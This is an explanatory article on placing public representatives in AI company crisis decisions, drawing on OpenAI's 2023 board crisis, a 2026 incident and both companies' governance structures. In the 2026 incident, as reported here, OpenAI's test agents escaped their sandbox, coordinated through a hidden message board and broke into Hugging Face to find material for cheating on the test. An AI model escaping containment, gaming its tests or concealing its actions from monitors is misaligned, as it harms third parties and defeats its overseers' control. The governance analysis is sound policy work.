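# A Government Representative in AI Company Crises

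## The idea and the crises behind it

A public representative in an AI company crisis is a person with public authority who takes part in the company's emergency decisions on behalf of people outside it. The idea concerns frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train AI models at or near the most capable level. These companies sometimes have to decide within days whether to stop a test, withdraw a model or dismiss a chief executive. The people who decide usually have money, jobs or reputations at stake, and the outsiders who would bear the harm have nobody there to represent them. Proposals range from having an official observe the decisions to having one take over.

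### What counts as a company crisis

A company crisis is one in which a developer must make a decision within hours or weeks, with poor information, and people outside the company may be seriously harmed. This definition excludes slow decisions with large social effects, because legislatures and courts have time to act, and fast decisions that harm only shareholders, because those are for the shareholders to handle.

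Crises at AI companies come in three kinds. In a safety incident, a model does something dangerous, or its developer discovers that it could. In a struggle over control, directors, executives, investors and staff fight over who runs the firm, and therefore over how cautious it will be. In financial distress, a developer runs short of money and has to choose what to cut, what to sell and to whom.

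The two best-known cases are a struggle over control and a safety incident. Financial distress is more a prospect than a past event, but the sums involved make it a serious one. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them extending years into the future. Anthropic and OpenAI both filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, according to Latitude Media, so their audited accounts were not publicly available. An official called in to help a failing developer at that point would have started with accounts that few outsiders had seen.

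The kinds of crisis also overlap. A disagreement about safety can turn into a fight over who controls the company, and a planned share sale gives a company more to lose by admitting to an accident.

### OpenAI's board, November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns and remained under the control of the nonprofit's board. The board had a duty to pursue the mission of building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) that "benefits all of humanity". Most of the money came from Microsoft, which had no seat on the board. Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023), in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation*, put Microsoft's investment at more than $13 billion, much of it in computing credit, in return for a reported 49 per cent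 of the company and 75 per cent of profits until Microsoft had recouped its investment.

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Three of the board's six members were founders. One of them, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, sided with the independent directors Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo against the other two, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft said it had known nothing beforehand. By Monday it had announced that Altman would join Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Sutskever, went on to sign a letter demanding that Altman return and the board resign. Within days the board took Altman back, and Toner and McCauley left.

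Almost everyone with leverage that week had their own interests at stake. Microsoft had billions invested and its access to the technology to protect. The staff had their jobs, and Microsoft's offer to hire them made their threat to leave together credible. Altman had his position and, reportedly, a new chip venture he was raising money for. The directors who fired him had a mission to defend, but also their own reputations for judgement. They had told people that destroying the company might be "consistent with the mission", and it is remarkable that a board could decide that alone.

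Lostri and colleagues' account of the week mentions no public official who took part or was even informed by the board. Neither does Chatham House's *The drama at OpenAI* (2023), published on 21 November while the outcome was still uncertain. It described the technology as controlled by "a tiny cadre of technology leaders, billion-dollar companies and venture capitalists".

It is harder to say how much the public had at stake, because the board never explained the firing. Lostri and colleagues inferred a dispute over caution, citing a letter in which researchers reportedly warned the board of an algorithmic advance shortly before the firing, but they conceded that the immediate cause was unclear. Chatham House said personal rivalry or jeopardised share sales could also explain it. Nobody with a public mandate was in a position to find out the cause. Outsiders lost little by being absent if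 the quarrel was personal, but if it was about a dangerous advance, a question of wide public concern was decided by which side could threaten a mass staff departure.

### OpenAI's escaped agents, May to July 2026

The safety incident took longer, and for most of it nobody at OpenAI knew there was a crisis. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards and put them in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model drove most of the activity, and no human directed it.

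Staff had seen pieces of the problem weeks earlier. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Agents that should have been working separately were sharing information through the board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing the company's technical account, reported that responders traced the alert to the message board and that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. The leaders responsible for that response did not know about the message board.

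Within days the agents had built a new one and got out again. From 11 to 13 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems, where they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose agents they were. It described the attack publicly on 16 July. OpenAI said that its own monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, that its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and that it announced its involvement on 21 July. But two Reuters sources, cited in Calcalist's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, said that OpenAI recognised its own agent only after reading Hugging Face's 16 July post. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the reporting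 contained inaccuracies but would not specify them.

Officials first learned of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which had contacted the FBI before OpenAI got in touch, according to one of Reuters' sources. But that was a report of a break-in by an unknown party, and it did not tell the FBI that a frontier developer had lost track of a model. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, was briefed, but Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* reported this only after OpenAI's announcement. On 23 July The National (2026) still could not establish whether OpenAI had notified the White House or the federal agencies responsible for cybersecurity. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but the statement, as relayed in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their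 Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, did not include a date.

In an earlier episode in May, OpenAI's agents allegedly took control of a German website, and this stayed secret for weeks, according to Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026). OpenAI later admitted that its incident reporting had to improve. The European Commission had an incident report from the company by 7 September, a spokesman said in The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

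US state law arguably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. California requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Arnold and Llerena (2026) analysed the definition of that term, which New York and Illinois share, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of its four categories require actual harm. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

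KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly because the test was meant to measure hacking skill, not deception, and their reading fits the wording better. They thought the condition about catastrophic risk was the hardest to satisfy. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, complained that the legislature's original version would have covered the incident and that industry lobbying had weakened it. Even a duty that clearly applied would not have brought officials in much sooner, because a fifteen-day deadline starting on 20 July would have ended on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI went public.

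OpenAI had plenty to lose from the story. It was preparing a share sale that could come the same year, and in the week after the disclosure Altman was in Washington pressing for a speedy rollout of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). This was a clear conflict of interest, because these stakes could pull the company's decision-makers away from the duty they owed. The conflict may not have affected what they did. By its own account, OpenAI announced its role a day after working it out, and it later paused some model work and delayed the release of its next model, Astra. The 27 June decision to let the test run and the early July decision to restart testing look worst in hindsight, but the published accounts show no sign that anyone making them was thinking about a share price, and they seem to have misunderstood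 what they were looking at.

In November 2023 a small group made an identifiable decision, and none of them represented the public. In the summer of 2026 a public representative on the board would probably have had nothing to vote on until 20 July, a week after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended. Someone with access to the monitoring alerts might have done better, but only if they had understood the alerts better than the engineers did.

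Observers also disagree about what sort of failure it was. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), took the immediate lesson to be that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more worried that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions. Because such failures could cross borders, it suggested that AI safety may be becoming a question of collective security as well as corporate governance. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that this framing treats corporate misconduct as a technical mystery and sidelines ordinary liability. If they are right, lawsuits and fines may be most of what is needed, and neither requires a government representative inside the company. The panel's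 worry instead supports early government involvement, since a court cannot undo an incident that has already spread.

### Five powers a representative might hold

Proposals for "putting someone in the room" differ widely in the combination of powers they would give that person. The scale below sorts those powers, though no single proposal sets it out.

| Power | What the holder may do | Everyday example |
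|---|---|---|
| Observe | Read the papers and attend the meetings | A poll watcher at an election count |
| Speak | Put questions and objections to the people deciding | A resident with three minutes at a planning meeting |
| Vote | Cast one vote among several | A parent on a school's governing board |
| Veto | Block a decision, without being able to impose another | The second signatory on a joint bank account |
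| Command | Give orders that the company must follow | A fire officer clearing a building |

The order runs from weakest to strongest on paper, but in practice a lone vote can count for less than a pointed question from someone who will later brief the legislature. When four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman in 2023, a seventh director with a public mandate could not have outvoted them, but could have asked for their reasons and kept a record of the answer. A veto could have held up the dismissal, but it would also have made the representative answerable for keeping Altman in place.

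The 2026 incident shows a gap in veto power. A veto applies only to decisions that someone submits for approval, and letting a test continue requires no approval. To stop the agents in June, an official would have needed the authority to order it and enough knowledge to use that authority. An observer could have told the people handling the July outage about the May sighting, which might have been more useful than a vote.

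Three existing roles resemble a public representative but differ from it in important ways. An ordinary regulator applies general rules to many firms, mostly from outside and often after the event. The European Commission gained enforcement powers over AI developers on 2 August 2026 and sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing their replies in early December, and that formal investigations could follow that month or in January, with fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. This enforcement may prove effective, but it is too slow to help someone deciding on a Sunday night whether to shut a system down. Governments can move faster when national security is at issue, as Washington did over Anthropic's Mythos model earlier in 2026,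 but they still act on the company from outside.

An auditor checks what a company has done and reports on it, as the outside investigators who examined the July incident did. The auditor has no part in the decision and need not hold public office.

The mission-minded director is the easiest of these to mistake for a public representative. In September 2026 OpenAI added Paul Christiano to its board and its nonprofit's board (Axios, *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, 2026). Christiano founded a nonprofit devoted to keeping AI in line with human interests and had been a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He may well press the interests of outsiders harder than many officials would, but he serves as the company's director. His former government job gives him experience but no public mandate, and no public body can remove him. Toner and McCauley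 were in much the same position in 2023.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea developed without a founding text, first through complaints about who was making the decisions and then through proposals that each offered part of an answer.

The events of November 2023 prompted many of the complaints. Lostri and colleagues concluded that companies could not credibly commit themselves to caution through clever corporate structures, and that government would have to impose any slowdown. They declined to say what the rules should look like. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, came closer to proposing an institution when she called on government to develop "a mechanism of independent oversight" in an interview for GZERO Media's *Like asking the butcher how to test his meat*. She also said that if the board was worried about OpenAI's new models, it should say so publicly.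 In INSEAD Knowledge's *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call*, governance specialists argued that no six people have the range of competence to decide how fast AI should develop for everyone's benefit, and that industries, governments or international bodies should settle such questions. They also thought the board was poorly composed, because it lacked experience and had failed to fill three vacancies.

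All of them wanted public authority over the companies, but none asked for an official to take part in the decision itself. The INSEAD argument also raises a doubt about that idea, because if six directors cannot judge on behalf of humanity, adding a seventh from the government may not solve the problem.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) is an early proposal to involve officials in the emergency itself. It would require a developer to notify a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering an incident. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment, investigate the cause with access to the model and its documentation, and require security improvements from all relevant developers. These powers go well beyond observing, and the containment role comes close to commanding the response. The official would still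 arrive from outside, after the company had recognised that something was wrong. In OpenAI's case, the 24 hours might have started in late May, on 27 June, on 5 July or on 20 July, depending on what counts as discovering an incident.

Calls of this kind multiplied after the escape. Jeffrey Ladish, whose organisation Palisade Research studies how AI agents behave, told Reuters that "there has to be government oversight" because it would not happen otherwise. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* listed questions for Congress to ask the company, including whether it had any internal protocol for deciding when to tell its leaders, the affected parties and the government. Asking after the fact is a modest start, but whoever designs a representative's office will need the answer, because such a protocol determines when the official learns of an incident.

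A separate argument concerned government ownership. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to give the government half of the leading AI companies, and that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's chief adviser on AI, opposed it. The version associated with President Trump would have given the government a passive stake, with no board seat and no votes. Both proposals were mainly about who shares in the wealth, but they raised the prospect of government directors. American Action Forum objected that officials on the boards of rival firms would all represent one owner and could end up steering the whole industry.

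Rosenbacke and colleagues gave the fullest statement of the problem in October 2026. They asked who outside a developer checks its decisions and what that person can do when they disagree. They found that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything, which on the scale above means observing and speaking. They proposed a named person answerable for every consequential decision, and an outside supervisor with the authority to stop it. They also insisted that this authority should have been used or tested under independent observation, since untested authority is only a claim. In their three-stage plan, companies would first publish who holds which powers, then sign contracts giving an outsider the authority to stop decisions, and law would come last. Until that last stage, the outsider could be a private body with no duty to the public beyond what its contract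 says.

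## Public interests, private conflicts and the limits of company boards

Giving an outsider the authority to block a company's decisions makes sense only if insiders would otherwise get some of them wrong. The usual reason to expect such mistakes is a conflict of interest, and a frontier developer in a crisis has several.

### The conflicts at work in a crisis

Equity is probably the largest conflict of interest. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), which made each co-founder's holding worth roughly $20 billion. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would still leave each with about $4 billion. The pledge weakens the personal financial motive, but a founder who plans to give $16 billion to good causes also wants the shares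 to hold their value.

Pay affects staff in a similar way, since they often hold shares too. A stock-market listing makes it easier for employees and early backers to sell their stakes, as Fortune (2026) noted when Anthropic filed its first papers in June. An employee who raises an alarm shortly before a listing puts their colleagues' payday at risk.

Investors and rivals also put pressure on the company. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value Anthropic's shares less because the company has a legal duty to the public as well as to them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a critical reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic will not slow its frontier work unless the whole industry does. He also thought the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate the improvement of its own AI. Managers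 who believe that will see any pause as helping a competitor.

Fear of lawsuits makes a company more careful beforehand, but once something has gone wrong, it also gives the company a reason to say little. Legal exposure can also discourage firm promises. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the safety framework the company publishes under state law. The one published in May 2026 is narrower than OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which it uses to judge whether a model is safe to release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by staff of two advocacy groups critical of OpenAI, pointed out that the older document commits the company to work with outside testers, while the new one says only that it "may" seek outside input.

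Loyalty to colleagues and friends also makes it hard for directors to dismiss an executive. Most of OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in 2023, and an independent review later attributed his dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to safety concerns (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). At Anthropic, the president, Daniela Amodei, chairs the board and is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a sibling is presumably harder to dismiss than a friend.

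These pressures can affect even people acting in good faith. Most of the pressures favour carrying on, and a crisis leaves little time to correct for them.

### A small model of the gap

Suppose a company is deciding whether to go ahead with something risky, such as releasing a model or continuing a test. Let *g* be the company's gain from going ahead, *p* the chance of serious harm and *L* the size of that harm in dollars. Let *s* be the share of the harm that the company itself would bear, through damages, fines and lost customers. A company that considers only its own interests proceeds if

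*g* > *s* · *p* · *L*

Now let *B* be the total benefit to everyone, including the company. The public as a whole gains only if

*B* > *p* · *L*

A hypothetical example shows how much the two tests can differ. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of a $50 billion harm, which gives an expected harm of $1 billion. If the company bears 10 per cent of it, its expected loss is $100 million. It stands to gain $300 million, so it proceeds. Whether this is good for the public depends on *B*, which the company did not need to calculate to make its decision.

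| Company's gain (*g*) | Total benefit (*B*) | Company's choice | Expected result for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $600 million | Proceeds | A loss of $400 million |
| $300 million | $1.5 billion | Proceeds | A gain of $500 million |
| $80 million | $1.5 billion | Stops | A missed gain of $500 million |

A representative who always said no would be right in the first row and wrong in the second. In the third row the company is too cautious, because nearly all the benefit would go to other people. This could happen with a model that is useful in medicine but earns little.

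In general, if the company captures a fraction *c* of the total benefit, then *g* = *c* · *B*, and the company proceeds when *B* is greater than (*s*/*c*) · *p* · *L*. This matches the public's test only if *s* equals *c*. A company that captures a larger share of the benefit than it bears of the harm will take too many risks, and one that captures a smaller share will take too few. In both rows the company bears a tenth of the harm, but it captures half the benefit in the first row and a fifth in the second.

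The traditional remedy is liability, which raises *s*. If courts made the company bear more than 30 per cent of the harm, it would stop in the first row. Unfortunately, it would also stop in the second, because its own figures are the same in both. Someone who looked at the total benefit could tell the two cases apart. This supports having a representative, but only if the representative weighs benefits as seriously as dangers and has some way of estimating them.

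In practice nobody knows *p* either. If the company's engineers honestly put the chance of harm at 0.5 per cent, the expected harm falls to $250 million and even the first row looks worthwhile for everyone. The disagreement is then about evidence, and a representative with no better evidence only adds another opinion. Conflicts of interest still matter, because people with billions at stake may find the lower estimate easier to believe.

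The model also leaves out conscience. Many people at these companies care about what happens to outsiders, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have built structures meant to give that concern legal force.

### The argument in five premises

Advocates rarely spell out every step, but the case for a public representative needs five premises:

1. Outsiders bear much of the harm.
2. The insiders who decide have conflicts of interest.
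3. Boards bound to a mission do not cure those conflicts.
4. Courts and regulators arrive too late.
5. A public official would decide better.

The fifth claim does not follow from the other four, because even if a company decides badly, an official might decide worse. Testing it requires looking at how officials have done in comparable jobs, while the other four can be tested on the companies themselves.

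The Hugging Face break-in partly supports the first premise. Around 700 of OpenAI's agents took part and carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend, according to Not For Private Gain. They stole internal credentials from a company that had no say in the test. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also got into other organisations' systems after their developers accidentally left them unconfined. But OpenAI was also harmed, because its agents gained administrator access to its research systems and read hundreds of stored credentials, and the damage was far below $50 billion.

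The share of a harm that falls on outsiders depends on the harm's size and kind. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's cash at $131 billion before its listing, so the company could have paid for the entire hypothetical loss above if a court had ordered it to. The company bears a smaller share when victims cannot prove who hurt them, when the harm exceeds its total assets, or when money cannot repair the harm. The first premise is therefore strongest for the largest harms, which have not happened yet.

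The second premise is easier to accept, and it applies to more than founders and staff. OpenAI appointed two new directors in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince. Not For Private Gain pointed out that both run companies that are important enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website. Such a conflict makes it harder to treat "independent director" as a guarantee of impartiality, though it does not prove that anyone has decided wrongly.

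### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received a 26 per cent stake, then worth about $130 billion. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, agreed not to object in return for 20 commitments. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) sets out the terms.

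The most important one requires members of the commercial board to consider only OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity when they decide a safety or security question, and to disregard shareholders' financial interests. In the model's terms, they may not count *g* for its own sake. They can balance the mission against profit in the ordinary way on everything else, including lobbying, where the two may well conflict.

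The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee is responsible for holding the company to this. It has a right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, and it can demand changes "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee therefore has a veto and a limited power to command. However, under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he designates first decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after an internal group of advisers assesses it, as Stokel-Walker explained.

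Only the nonprofit appoints the commercial company's directors, and it can dismiss them. Shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, so a director whom investors considered too cautious would have some reason to fear dismissal.

As elected officials, the two attorneys general are the only people in the arrangement with a public mandate. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorneys general's staff at least quarterly, and members of one of the nonprofit's board committees must be available twice a year. OpenAI must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or a change to the company's mission. They can go to court if the nonprofit's directors neglect their duties, for instance by allowing a dangerous release for commercial reasons. But they have no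 seat at OpenAI and take no part in its decisions.

Even critics preferred the final agreements to OpenAI's original plan of December 2024, which would have left the nonprofit as a minority shareholder that gave money to good causes. Not For Private Gain called the agreements a substantial improvement, and Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker much the same.

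The committee has also used its powers. Zico Kolter, who chairs it, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said the committee had twice formally requested a model's delay, its requests for more information had held up other models, and it had met no pushback. This is the best evidence against the third premise, because a body bound to a mission slowed a company with a strong commercial reason to hurry. But the evidence is thin, because Kolter was describing his own committee and the public does not know when or why it intervened.

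The main criticism is that most of the people who would have to overrule the commercial board also sit on it. When Not For Private Gain reviewed the agreements in September 2026, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not serve on both boards. The agreements require at least one more such director by late October 2026, and Paul Christiano seems to meet that requirement. Axios had reported that he joined both boards, but Stokel-Walker describes him as a foundation director who observes the commercial board without a vote. Even with him, only two directors have undivided loyalties. Aprill said of the rest that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

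The nonprofit also has a financial stake, worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, and it will receive more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this would lead the committee to favour speed. The money is for charity, so no committee member would keep it, and spending it well would count as a public benefit. It is still odd to give the body that can stop a release such a large reward for growth.

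Staffing may be a bigger weakness than motive. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help it oversee the company. The nonprofit had no chief executive either. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the commercial company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He may have been speaking loosely, but the agreements divide the work differently.

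The September review rated OpenAI compliant on five of the 20 commitments, including the committee's power to require safety measures. It presumed compliance on eight more, often because nothing suggested otherwise. It rated three as potentially noncompliant: the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions, the resources that the company owes the nonprofit, and the requirement that a majority of directors be independent. The remaining four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. Campaigners made these judgements from public information, so the ratings of potential noncompliance are tentative.

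The evidence on the mission-only duty is indirect. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It resumed hacking tests only three days after the outage of 4 July. Those choices look careless, but they do not show that any director put money ahead of the mission. Later events suggest that OpenAI was willing to accept some delay for the sake of safety. In August it slowed its training and promised to update the Preparedness Framework, which it had last revised in April 2025. It then restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The framework still contained no safeguards for a model with "critical" hacking ability, the level OpenAI had assigned to its forthcoming Astra, so the company was devising them as it went.

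OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes, and that information would help most in judging the third premise. The committee oversees model development as well as release, so it probably had the authority to step in, but it could hardly have done so if nobody had told it about the problem. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation, but that role comes after the break-in.

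### Anthropic's trust after the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), the company and a few existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares. These were worth about $93.5 billion at the offer price. The buyers got very little say in how the company is run.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), says that directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. This protects directors from investor lawsuits when they put safety ahead of profit. But the duty is looser than the one OpenAI's directors owe on safety questions, where shareholders' interests do not count.

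The holders of two special shares control who sits on the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five people with no financial interest in the company, holds one share, which lets it elect four of the seven directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, their votes follow those of the public shareholders. The founders' special share ceases to exist once the number of founders in the arrangement has been below three for 90 days.

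In late October the trust had four members and a vacancy. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chaired it. The others were Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the trustees choose their own successors, and the agreement that governs them is not public.

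The strongest argument for the trust is that public shareholders cannot vote out a cautious board, however much money its caution costs them. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, presented the design as a way for Anthropic to pursue what it considers best for humanity without giving in to investor pressure. This protection may matter more now that the shares trade every day. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expected the listing to put increasing pressure on the structure.

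Trustees without shares also avoid the most obvious conflict of interest. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the structure was among the most interesting experiments in corporate governance he had seen. He also called it "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that the founders had helped select the first trustees.

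In a crisis the trust's powers look slow and indirect, because the trustees could only speak to the people making the decisions or replace some of them. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Their influence therefore comes mainly from choosing directors and giving advice. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions, which seems too strong. Frazier could not find an explicit rule in the prospectus that the board decides whether to release a dangerous model. The board does have a safety and risk committee, made up of the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

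Replacing them may be harder than it sounds. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch, says that one of the trust's four directors is "designated", and that the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for that seat and put the matter to an employee vote. The same applies if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. The trust has only four of the seven seats, so it could lose control of the board if it lost that vote. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

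Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit in 2023 after the board fired Sam Altman. Employees might similarly vote against the trust if it moved against a popular chief executive just as their shares became easy to sell. Their vote may still be a sensible check on the trustees, who answer to nobody outside the trust and could do a lot of damage if they were foolish or captured. But employees are a poor substitute for the public because they share most of the company's conflicts of interest.

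In October the trust did not have the board majority it has on paper, because one of its four seats was empty. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. Under the company's charter at the time, as loops noted, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided any vote that split along those lines that month.

There is little evidence so far of how the trust behaves under strain. Its appointment of Narasimhan in April 2026 shows that it can choose directors, but filling a vacancy is a much milder act than removing someone the founders want to keep. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety, and the trustees' backgrounds partly support his view. But Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, and few AI safety researchers have made decisions under that kind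 of pressure.

OpenAI's committee has explicit power over releases, but most members of its parent board also run the business. Anthropic's trustees are more independent but have no such power. OpenAI made its promises to two elected officials who can sue over them, whereas Anthropic created its trust itself. Neither company gives anyone with a public mandate a role in crisis decisions.

The third premise therefore needs softening. Mission-bound bodies can restrain a company when a decision reaches them early enough, as Kolter's two delays suggest. They are much weaker when events move quickly and nobody tells them, or when acting would mean a fight with the founders and staff. A public representative would escape some of the conflicts but would depend on the same staff for information. A part-time official with no technical help could easily know as little as the committee may have known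 in July.

### Whether courts and regulators come too late

The timing seems at first to settle the fourth premise. The attorneys general are entitled to quarterly meetings with OpenAI's executives, but the intrusion at Hugging Face lasted three days and could have fallen entirely between a June meeting and a September one.

But a court can affect a decision long before it rules. A company that expects to pay damages in two years already counts them today, as part of *s*. The attorneys general also got their 20 commitments from OpenAI before the damage was done and without a trial, because the company needed them not to object. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, reminded the company afterwards that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". The threat may have done some good that nobody can measure.

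Even when courts act late, they can also uncover things that nobody else has. OpenAI had not volunteered Kolter's account of the two delays or Taylor's description of the nonprofit. Both came out under oath, in a lawsuit brought by a rival.

Being late matters most when the harm is irreversible or too large for the company to pay for. A later judgement cannot undo irreversible harm, and the threat of damages is a weaker deterrent when the harm exceeds what the company can pay, because it cannot lose more than it has. The first premise is also strongest for these harms, so the case for a representative depends on a fairly small set of extreme events and is weaker for the ordinary accidents that lawsuits and fines can handle.

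Officials can sometimes act quickly enough but lack the information they need. Judges can issue emergency orders within hours, and Washington acted fast over Anthropic's Mythos model. In early July the attorneys general could have asked a judge to halt OpenAI's tests, but they would have needed to know that the agents had already escaped once. Even the OpenAI leaders who handled the 4 July outage did not know about the message board.

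## The resident supervisor

American bank regulators long ago faced a similar shortage of information and responded by placing officials inside the largest banks before anything went wrong. Under this practice, which they call supervision, officials continuously oversee one firm, with wide access to its information and discretion over how to respond. Some researchers now want similar officials at frontier AI developers, and private evaluators have started working inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

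### How examiners work inside a bank

Three federal agencies supervise American banks: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. A dedicated team of officials, called examiners, follows each of the largest banks all year. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest banking groups. The Comptroller's office tends to keep staff permanently at the bank, while British regulators mostly work from their own offices. Being based at the bank therefore seems to matter less than having the same people watch the same bank.

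The law lets examiners read internal documents and risk assessments, interview employees at every level and look at new products before they go on sale, according to Wills in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*. Large banks also send them daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and reading these takes up most of a team's time. Examiners regularly meet people at the bank, from directors to specialists in a single line of business, and ask how they became comfortable with a particular decision.

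Tarullo (2026), a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, explains in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* why rules alone are not enough. He points out that a regulator can measure a factory's pollution but cannot measure a bank's chance of failing. Bank rules instead set minimums for things regulators can measure, such as capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. A bank can meet every minimum and still be fragile. For example, an early set of international rules required no capital against credit lines of up to a year, so banks offered many lines that lasted just under a year. The public could not see this, but two supervisors at the New York Fed noticed and reported it.

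AI developers pose much the same problem, although Tarullo does not apply this argument to them. Nobody can directly measure the chance that a model will cause a disaster, so safety rules rely on test results, and a developer can pass the tests without being safe.

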